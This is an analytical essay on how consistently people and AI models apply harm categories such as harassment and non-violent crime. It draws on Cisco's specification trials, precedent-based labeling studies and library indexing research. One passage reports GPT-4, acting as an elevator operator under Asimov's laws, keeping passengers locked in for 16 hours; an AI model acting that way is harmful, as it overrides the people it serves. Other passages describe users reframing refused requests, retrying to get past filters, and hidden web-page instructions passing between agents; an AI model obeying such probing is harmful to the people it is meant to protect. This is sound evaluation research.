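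For each conversation, readers judge separately whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm (intent) and whether harmful material appeared (content). If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, the conversation has harassing intent but no harassing content. A company that only wants to block harmful text can then ignore the request, while one that wants to investigate repeat abusers can record it.

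Berlin and Swanda use disagreement between models to find gaps in a specification. Models from different companies apply the specification to real conversations. An AI system then traces each disagreement to the passage that caused it and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The models' majority vote doesn't determine what the category should mean.

GPT-5.4 applied six definitions of each category to 392 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, to test how much the definition matters. Four definitions came from OpenAI, Meta, MLCommons and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The other two were Cisco's paragraph-long definition and its full specification. Four people also labeled the requests using the specification. For hate speech, any two of the seven sets of labels differed on only 3 to 20 requests per 1,000. For non-violent crime, they differed on 209 to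 587 per 1,000, so changing only the definition can reverse a single model's verdict on more than half of the requests.

They then compared three of the human raters with three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six had the same specification. The table shows how many requests per 1,000 did not get a unanimous verdict on intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
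| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The gap is large only for non-violent crime, and much of it may come from disagreement about piracy. At a rate of 301 per 1,000, the three people split on about 118 of the 392 requests. About 100 HarmBench requests resemble "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" The specification lists piracy as a non-violent crime, but three of the four human raters didn't flag these requests. If all 100 were among the 118, the raters split on only about 18 of the other 292 requests, or 6%. Reminding them that piracy counts as a non-violent crime might then have removed most of their disagreement.

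Berlin and Swanda traced the raters' departures from the text to two habits. Raters who had put a request under one category, such as financial harm, often didn't also mark it as non-violent crime. They also flagged alarming language without checking for the required elements, such as a death threat with no identifiable target. The models judged each category separately, so they couldn't make the first mistake. Berlin and Swanda think that better training would reduce the second, but that retraining people after every revision would cost too much. A model can read the current version for every conversation.

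The comparison also favored the models in one respect, because Cisco had revised its specifications by looking for passages that models read differently but hadn't searched in the same way for passages that confuse people.

### From a paragraph to a specification

Every request in HarmBench was written to be harmful, so Berlin and Swanda used WildChat for a more ordinary mix. In each category they sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's system had flagged as suspicious and 1,000 that looked harmless, then weighted the results to match how often each kind occurs in real traffic. Six models labeled every conversation twice, once using Cisco's paragraph and once using the specification. The table shows how often, per 1,000 conversations, two of the models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6.

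| Category and question | GPT-5.4, paragraph | GPT-5.4, specification | Gemini 3.1 Pro, paragraph | Gemini 3.1 Pro, specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, intent | 24.1 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| Harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent crime, intent | 10.1 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Non-violent crime, content | 8.1 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Hate speech, intent | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
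| Hate speech, content | 12.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Disagreement fell in every row. The largest reduction was 57-fold, for GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model whose disagreement with Opus about harassing intent fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. The margins of error are wide, so the true reduction could be about 20-fold or well over 100-fold. Gemini's reduction for hate speech content was too small to distinguish from chance.

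This is much stronger evidence for longer instructions than the trials of definitions with library indexers, which found little or no benefit. Berlin and Swanda added rulings on particular kinds of case as well as definitions. The model's ability still mattered, since even with the specification, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, disagreed with Opus about harassing intent 5.9 times per 1,000. Across all the categories, 93% of Nano's disagreements with Opus were cases where Nano flagged the conversation and Opus didn't. Nano often reacted to a harmful word without applying the exclusion that followed.

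Some of the reduction comes from narrowing the categories. Cisco's paragraph on harassment covers "threatening or abusive language" and doesn't require a real target, so a model could flag a user who swears at the chatbot or writes a cruel fictional character. The specification excludes both, and under it as few as 16 of the sampled conversations counted as harassment. Two models that flag fewer conversations have fewer chances to disagree. Like other figures for raw agreement, the rates per 1,000 also include all the conversations that both models passed.

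Agreement could also be high when the text didn't say what people thought it should. The first version of the harassment specification excluded political criticism of public figures, and models following it missed 65% of the HarmBench requests that the human raters considered harassment. Of the 26 requests they missed, 17 were for made-up, defamatory claims about named politicians. Cisco corrected the specification in small steps, but models following version 1.5 still missed 48%.

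Outsiders can't check much of this. Berlin and Swanda didn't release the specifications, because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behavior and examples of attacks. They have a commercial interest in the result, since Cisco's customers use filters that depend on these labels. They didn't test which parts of a specification help most, so nobody knows whether forty lines of rulings alone would have worked as well as the full three hundred lines.

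### The 191 disagreements that remained

The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on the WildChat conversations, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda read a random sample of these disagreements and concluded that most came from genuine ambiguity and few from a model failing to follow instructions. Typically, each model cited a real but different passage of the specification. A person could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the text didn't specify.

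More than 30 cases involved role-play aimed at real people. In another 20 or more, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational discussion. In at least 15, a chatbot abused its own user, and the specification didn't make clear whether the user counted as a target.

The specification's text resolves some of the disagreements. One user quoted a slur from a song and asked whether it was normal to hear it in music. GPT-5.4 marked the slur as hateful content, but the specification excludes reporting on hate speech, so Opus was right to pass it. In other cases the text supports both sides. One user wanted to build a botnet, a network of computers under one person's remote control, on their own machines "for learning", and asked how to make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus relied on the specification's allowance for a plausible lawful purpose, while the other five models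 treated hiding the network as a sign of a crime.

Cisco had tried to deal with such doubts by giving each category a level of conservatism, where "high" means flagging only unambiguous cases. The models then disagreed about which cases were unambiguous, an instance of higher-order vagueness. A ruling on botnets would settle the botnet case, and Cisco adds such rulings whenever it investigates a disagreement. But Berlin and Swanda warn that models may have trouble following a specification as its list of exceptions grows.

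### Deciding by precedent

Courts in countries such as the United States also settle doubtful cases by following earlier decisions. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned this practice into a procedure for labelers. Software finds past cases whose text resembles the new one. The labeler marks as precedents those that are similar in the ways that matter. The new case then automatically gets the most common decision among these precedents.

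In the first version of the study, from October 2023, 156 people recruited online judged cases from the discussion site Reddit. One task was to decide whether the author of a post had behaved badly in a personal conflict, and the other was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove a comment. Chen and Zhang chose 48 hard cases for each task, for which copying the decisions on the most similar past cases would have given the right answer at most half the time. Five people judged each case using the community's written rules, and five others judged it using precedents.

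| Task | Method | Matched the community's decision | Agreement between people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conflicts | Rules | 49.6% | −0.132 |
| Personal conflicts | Precedents | 59.2% | 0.131 |
| Comments | Rules | 50.8% | −0.105 |
| Comments | Precedents | 61.7% | 0.328 |

People who used the rules agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Precedents improved agreement on both tasks, though an agreement score of 0.131 is still very low. The gain in accuracy was statistically reliable for the comments but not for the personal conflicts.

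The precedents seem to have helped mainly because labelers had to follow them. Chen and Zhang also asked people in the precedent group for their own verdicts after reading the past cases. These verdicts agreed with each other much less than the automatic ones did, and matched the community's decisions only 53.7% and 47.9% of the time on the two tasks. People also disagreed about which past cases were precedents, with kappa slightly below zero on both tasks.

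A procedure like this can produce agreement even if the labelers use no judgment. Suppose two people see the same 15 past comments, of which moderators removed 11 and kept 4. Each person marks five at random, and the majority of those five determines the verdict. Most of the five will be removed comments 92% of the time, so the two people will reach the same verdict 86% of the time. Some of the improvement in kappa may have come from this effect.

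The published version, from August 2025, reports a different experiment. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to judge comments from their own community. Another 60 people, in two groups with different experiences of online abuse, rated how toxic social media posts were. This time the researchers measured only accuracy, meaning how often people matched past decisions or ratings, and not how often they agreed with each other. Precedents raised accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points in four of the five groups. The fifth group, from the community that discusses personal conflicts, showed no reliable gain. The largest improvement, in a community about the coronavirus, is based on only ten comments.

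GPT-4 Turbo followed the same pattern, with gains of 21 to 33 points in the same four groups. Past decisions contain information that a community's written rules leave out, such as how lenient its moderators are in practice. This is an advantage if the aim is to reproduce those moderators' decisions. But precedents will also reproduce the moderators' mistakes, and they help less with new kinds of cases. Chen and Zhang tested one model at a time, so their results don't show whether precedents would make different models agree.

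### Trusting the model's judgment

Some developers have instead come to rely less on fixed rules and more on a model's understanding of what the rules are for. Anthropic, for example, has moved away from lists like the one He and colleagues tested. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says developers can guide a model by encouraging it to follow clear rules and decision procedures or by cultivating good judgment. When the document came out in January, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson's statement that models facing new situations must "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

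OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) argues that as AI systems become more capable and widely used, they need a clear public framework for how they should behave. The company's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec relies more on a model's judgment in cases the instructions don't cover, but still sets firm boundaries.

There is a good case for flexible standards, because open texture prevents any specification from settling every case in advance, and a flexible standard can adapt to circumstances its author didn't foresee. Under Cisco's first harassment specification, models allowed invented scandals about politicians because the text excluded political criticism from harassment. A model that applied the exclusion according to its purpose might not have counted a fabricated scandal as criticism. Agreement between different models also matters less when a company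 is guiding its own chatbot, but the chatbot should still treat similar requests alike, and users need some idea of what it will do.

None of these trials tested a document that relies mainly on judgment. The closest evidence comes from the "broad" strategy, an instruction to read a rule by its purpose. Across the five rules that divided the panel most, it made the models somewhat more consistent, lowering average entropy from 0.67 to 0.59. The "narrow" strategy, an instruction to ignore purpose and apply the words, had about the same effect, lowering it to 0.58. These were older and smaller models, and they were following a short instruction. Training a model to understand the reasons for its rules might have a larger effect.

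Cisco's remaining disagreements are less encouraging. Many arose where the specification left models to judge how suspicious to be, and capable models from different companies judged differently. Both versions of Chen and Zhang's study are also discouraging, because people who read the precedents and then used their own judgment usually did little better than people with rules.

A broad principle can also lead a single model to a bad decision. He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and GPT-4 shut the doors. When the researchers said that 16 hours had passed and one passenger was crying, it still kept the doors shut because it rated the virus as the greater harm. A ruling that the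 robot may not imprison its passengers would have covered this case, but Asimov would have had to anticipate elevators when he wrote the laws.

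## An estimate of the disagreement that remains

None of these studies measured residual disagreement directly, so an estimate has to combine results reported as Hooper's measure, kappa, raw agreement, entropy or disagreements per 1,000 conversations. Positive agreement is the most useful common scale because it measures how often a second reader would flag a case that the first flagged.

### One scale for the evidence

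The formula 2*H* / (1 + *H*) converts Hooper's measure, *H*, to positive agreement. Mork and colleagues list 48% for MEDLINE's main subject headings, which converts to 65%. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva give a range of 10% to 60% for indexing studies since the 1960s, which converts to 18% to 75%.

For yes-or-no labels, positive agreement is 1 − *m* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of cases each reader flagged and *m* is the number only one of them flagged. With this formula, the estimate can include the three models that judged whether answers followed OpenAI's specification. Based on their published figures, positive agreement about violations is between 56% and 73% for every pair of models.

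| Readers and task | Published figure | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE indexers, routine tags such as "Male" | Hooper's measure, 75% | 86% |
| MEDLINE indexers, places | Hooper's measure, 57% | 72% |
| MEDLINE indexers, main subject headings | Hooper's measure, 48% | 65% |
| Two people judging harm to disabled people | Kappa, 0.31 | 48% |
| Pairs of small safety classifiers | Kappa, 0.47 to 0.66 | 55% to 72% |
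| Pairs of models judging compliance with OpenAI's specification | Raw agreement, 68% to 77% | 56% to 73% |

Researchers wrote or selected the material for the bottom three rows to be sensitive or difficult, so the people who read it would probably agree more often about everyday cases. The average entropies that He and colleagues reported can't go in the table because they don't show how many conversations each model classified as breaking the rule.

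Indexing researchers usually averaged the scores of separate pairs, so the converted indexing figures are probably a little too high, as the figure for Iivonen's indexers was. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, point out that the formula stays exact if researchers add up the counts for all the pairs before dividing.

### When flags are rare

Suppose two models each flag 20 of 1,000 conversations, and 14 of those conversations are the same. Each model flags 6 that the other passes, so they differ on 12 and agree on 98.8% of the total. But their positive agreement is 70%, because 14 of each model's 20 flags match the other's.

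The very low rates in Cisco's trial need the same caution. With the full harassment specification, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in only 0.7 of every 1,000 conversations. Berlin and Swanda had weighted their sample to match real traffic, in which about 0.88% of conversations were suspected harassment. The 200 suspicious conversations in the sample therefore stood for 8.8 of every 1,000, and the 1,000 harmless-looking ones stood for the rest. A single disagreement about a harmless-looking conversation would have added about 1 per 1,000 to the total. Since the total was only 0.7, all the disagreements must have been about suspicious conversations. The two models must therefore have disagreed about roughly 16 of those 200 conversations, or 8%.

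Berlin and Swanda don't report how many conversations each model flagged, but they mention that as few as 16 counted as harassment under the specification. If one model flagged 16 conversations and the two models disagreed on 16, their positive agreement was at most 67%. It could be higher if both flagged many more. The specification may still have been a great improvement on Cisco's paragraph, but a disagreement rate of 0.7 per 1,000 doesn't mean that the models almost always agreed about what harassment is.

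The low disagreement about hate speech in the HarmBench trial may have a similar explanation. HarmBench has no hate speech section, so most of its requests probably gave readers little reason to consider the category. Berlin and Swanda instead attribute the low disagreement to the category's tight boundaries.

### Clear and borderline cases

Berlin and Swanda reported the HarmBench results as the share of requests on which three models weren't unanimous. On a yes-or-no question, three models can only split two against one, so two of the three pairs disagree. Multiplying the share by two thirds therefore gives the average disagreement between two models. The table below applies this to HarmBench and adds the same three models' average disagreement on ordinary conversations. All figures are for intent, per 1,000 cases.

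| Category | People, HarmBench | Models, HarmBench | Models, ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29 | 25 | 0.7 |
| Non-violent crime | 201 | 56 | 1.1 |
| Hate speech | 15 | 9 | 0.5 |

The models had the same specifications in both tests, yet they disagreed about 20 to 50 times as often on HarmBench. A simple formula shows how a change in the cases can do this:

*D* = *q* · *d*(borderline) + (1 − *q*) · *d*(clear)

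*D* is the overall rate of disagreement between two readers, *q* is the share of cases that are borderline, and the two *d* terms are the rates of disagreement on borderline and clear cases. Suppose readers disagree on 40% of borderline cases and 0.2% of clear ones. They will disagree about 6 times per 1,000 cases if 1% of cases are borderline, and about 281 times per 1,000 if 70% are. The 40% is close to what Hampton's threshold curve predicts for items of middling typicality, but the 0.2% is a guess at how often people make slips.

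People who probe a limit raise *q*. Someone who is refused a threatening letter may ask for a firm reminder, then for a scene in which a character writes the threat, then for a "training example" of intimidation. Each refusal gives the user a reason to move closer to the boundary, so attempts accumulate there. A company also raises *q* for its human reviewers if it sends them only the conversations that its software flags as doubtful.

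When readers apply a category inconsistently, a persistent user is also more likely to get past the limit. If a filter stops a borderline request 60% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five attempts will get through. A low rate of disagreement on ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence that the limit will hold against people who are trying to get past it.

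### How well the analogy with indexing holds

Indexing studies provide the longest record of professionals applying category names, but their figures probably exaggerate how often readers dispute a category's boundary. As MEDLINE's place names suggested, much of the disagreement is about which topics deserve a term. The seven-point gap in positive agreement between place names and main subject headings roughly measures how much harder subjects are to define than places, and it accounts for only a fifth of the mismatches on subject headings.

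Two other features of indexing add disagreement that has little to do with boundaries. The National Library of Medicine paid its contract indexers by the article, which encouraged them to work quickly, according to Mork and colleagues. Most studies also gave indexers no credit for choosing different terms with related meanings. Medelyan and Witten's *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus* proposes correcting this by turning each indexer's terms into a vector, a list of numbers that can reflect relations between terms, and measuring the angle between the vectors.

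Other differences make safety work harder than indexing. Safety readers must deal with users who disguise their requests and with situations that earlier policy writers had no reason to consider. For example, an AI agent may read a web page with hidden instructions and then pass a harmful request to a second agent. A reader judging whether the conversation shows harmful intent must first decide whose intent counts.

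In the EUROVOC review, a second professional accepted or rejected each indexing term. That makes it the best guide from indexing to yes-or-no labeling, but its reviewers didn't face disguised requests either.

### Why definitions helped models but not indexers

Definitions did little or nothing to reduce disagreement between library indexers, while Cisco's specifications reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. The Spanish indexers had 1,436 brief scope notes that only defined terms. Cisco's text was much more detailed, with more than 300 lines about harassment alone, and it included rulings on particular kinds of case.

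Cisco's rulings also addressed the usual cause of disagreement between models, which was a difference in what they counted as part of the category. Indexers, however, often disagreed about what was worth recording, and defining terms would not settle that.

Berlin and Swanda favor a third explanation, memory load. They argue that a person can't keep such a long document in mind while labeling, especially since Cisco's raters had to apply every category's specification to each conversation. A model receives one specification at a time, with instructions to check the conversation against each criterion and example before answering.

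The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Non-violent crime was the only category in which people were much less consistent than the models, and piracy may account for much of that gap. Cisco also didn't test people with the short definitions, so we can't tell from its trial how much the long definitions helped them.

Finally, the two sets of trials used different measures. Hooper's measure ignores cases that neither reader flags, while Cisco's rate per 1,000 includes them and falls whenever a category becomes narrower. Suppose two models each flag 40 of 1,000 conversations under a short definition and share 30 of them. Under a narrower definition, each flags only 4, and they share 3. Their disagreements fall tenfold, from 20 per 1,000 to 2, but positive agreement stays at 75%. Part of Cisco's 57-fold reduction probably comes from this effect, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing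 how many conversations each model flagged.

### What the disagreement consists of

Even a large reduction doesn't show what kind of disagreement is left. The cases that divided Cisco's raters and models include examples of slips, missing rulings, differing values and residual disagreement:

| Cause | Request | Why readers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Instructions for making a nitazene, a synthetic opioid | One of four people seems to have treated it as a chemical weapon, not a drug |
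| Missing ruling | An article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was exaggerated | The hate speech specification didn't mention denial of genocide |
| Differing values | How to download a copyrighted film for free | The specification listed piracy as a crime, but three of four people apparently didn't regard it as one |
| Residual disagreement | How people smoke methamphetamine | The specification allowed a similar question about pirating software, but methamphetamine is more dangerous |

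Some of these examples could belong in a different row. The people who allowed the film request may have forgotten the line about piracy rather than rejected it. Missing rulings and differing values can also overlap. Oesterling and colleagues cite a principle that calls for "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is unclear, and anyone who clarifies it has to choose whose idea of brotherhood to follow.

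Slips are hard to identify too, because a reader who changes an answer hasn't necessarily been careless. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and assign each segment to one of seven categories, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The divisions stayed fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels reached only 0.17 to 0.29. A careless reader would probably have moved the divisions as well. The expert had also invented the categories, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes.

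When the expert reread a passage, they often gave it the label of a neighboring one, perhaps because the stages of the story overlap. But the expert worked from the category names alone, and written definitions might have made the labels more consistent. The study also covers only one person and an unusually interpretive task. Three AI models repeated their own labels more consistently than the expert did, but their runs weren't months apart, as the expert's readings were.

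Researchers also differ on how to handle the disagreement that remains. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank argues that people may label a case differently because it is subjective or has two plausible answers, and that researchers lose information when they reduce the labels to one. Berlin and Swanda treat the same kind of case as a gap that the limit's author should fill. A limit needs a single answer for each case, but a record of how readers split would show its author which answers were close to arbitrary.

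A category's author who ruled on every case in a test set could reduce disagreement on that set to nearly zero without making the category any clearer for other cases. Residual disagreement therefore has to mean the disagreement about new cases that remains once further rulings of the same kind stop reducing it.

### A test that would separate the causes

A test could measure each of these causes in turn:

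1. An author writes specifications for several concrete and several abstract categories. Researchers collect one set of cases from ordinary conversations and another from people they pay to get forbidden requests past the limits, and they report the two sets separately.
2. Trained people and models from several companies label every case, judging one category at a time. Half the people receive only the category names, which shows how much the specifications help.
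3. All the readers label the same cases again, people after a month and models in a new session. This shows how much of the disagreement between readers would occur even if they had the same leanings.
4. To find slips, readers recheck the disputed cases with the specification open but without seeing anyone else's answers. They also recheck some undisputed cases, because people may change an answer merely because someone has questioned it. The excess of changes on disputed cases gives an estimate of slips.
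5. To find differences in values, readers say what the specification requires and, separately, what they think it should require. If two readers agree about the requirement but one labeled the case by personal preference, the dispute was about values.
6. The author writes rulings for half of the remaining kinds of dispute, chosen at random. Readers then label new cases of every kind. If disagreement falls further for the kinds with rulings, the difference shows how much came from missing rulings.
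7. The author continues to add rulings until another round no longer reduces disagreement on new cases. What remains is residual disagreement.

The third step matters for models as well as people. Berlin and Swanda ran each model only once per definition, and they acknowledge that a model can label a borderline case differently when it rereads the same specification. Abercrombie and colleagues recommend measuring this kind of change in people because it helps explain why people disagree with each other.

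The test would need many cases. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that eight readers who flag 35% of cases need at least 95 cases to measure a raw agreement of about 80% to within five percentage points. Three readers need 144. A set of 95 cases would include about 33 flagged ones, but if readers flag only 1% of ordinary conversations, finding 33 would take about 3,300 conversations. Positive agreement is harder to measure. Its margin of error was about twice as wide as that for raw agreement in Vanbelle and colleagues' hypothetical example of five obstetricians judging 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Researchers could save effort by including extra suspicious conversations and weighting the results, as Cisco did, provided they also published the number of flags.

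### Concrete and abstract categories

Until someone runs a test like this, the best available estimate is a rough range. The ranges below give the share of one reader's flags that another competent reader would reject, which is 100% minus positive agreement. They assume ordinary cases, a good specification, and readers who have corrected their slips and agreed to apply the author's values.

A reasonable range for concrete categories, which depend on a feature readers can check, such as whether a message includes a home address, is 1% to 5%. The best evidence comes from the indexing of randomized trials in MEDLINE, where human indexers missed about 3% of the relevant articles. If about 5% of their labels were also wrong and two indexers made their errors independently, each would reject at most about 8% of the other's labels. Some of those errors were slips, so the disagreement that remains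 without them should be smaller. It could be close to zero where a limit depends on a known number, such as an age of 18.

For abstract categories, such as harassment or pity, a reasonable range for the remaining disagreement is 10% to 35%. The lower figure is slightly below the 13% to 22% of terms that EUROVOC reviewers rejected, because they rejected some of those terms as unimportant. The upper figure matches the rate of disagreement on MEDLINE's main subject headings, which includes slips and differences over what to record. Safety readers in the conversion table rejected between 27% and 52% of each other's flags, but they had harder cases, and most had shorter instructions. The calculation for Gemini and Opus suggests that a disagreement rate of about a third is possible even with a 300-line specification, if one of them flagged as few as 16 conversations.

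An operator can turn these ranges into rates of disagreement. If each reader flags 9 of every 1,000 conversations, 10% to 35% means about 2 to 6 disagreements per 1,000. If each flags half of a set of difficult requests, the same range means 100 to 350 per 1,000, and the true figure would probably be near or above the top of that range because more of the cases would be borderline.

The basis for both ranges is weak. They combine results from librarians, paid labelers and AI models who did different tasks under different rules, and the end points are partly a matter of judgment. The concrete range depends mainly on one medical category. For the abstract range, the most relevant evidence comes from a company that published neither its specifications nor the number of conversations each model flagged. Many categories also combine concrete and abstract elements. "Non-violent crime" includes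 selling a controlled drug, which a reader can often check against a list, and intimidation, which has no such list.
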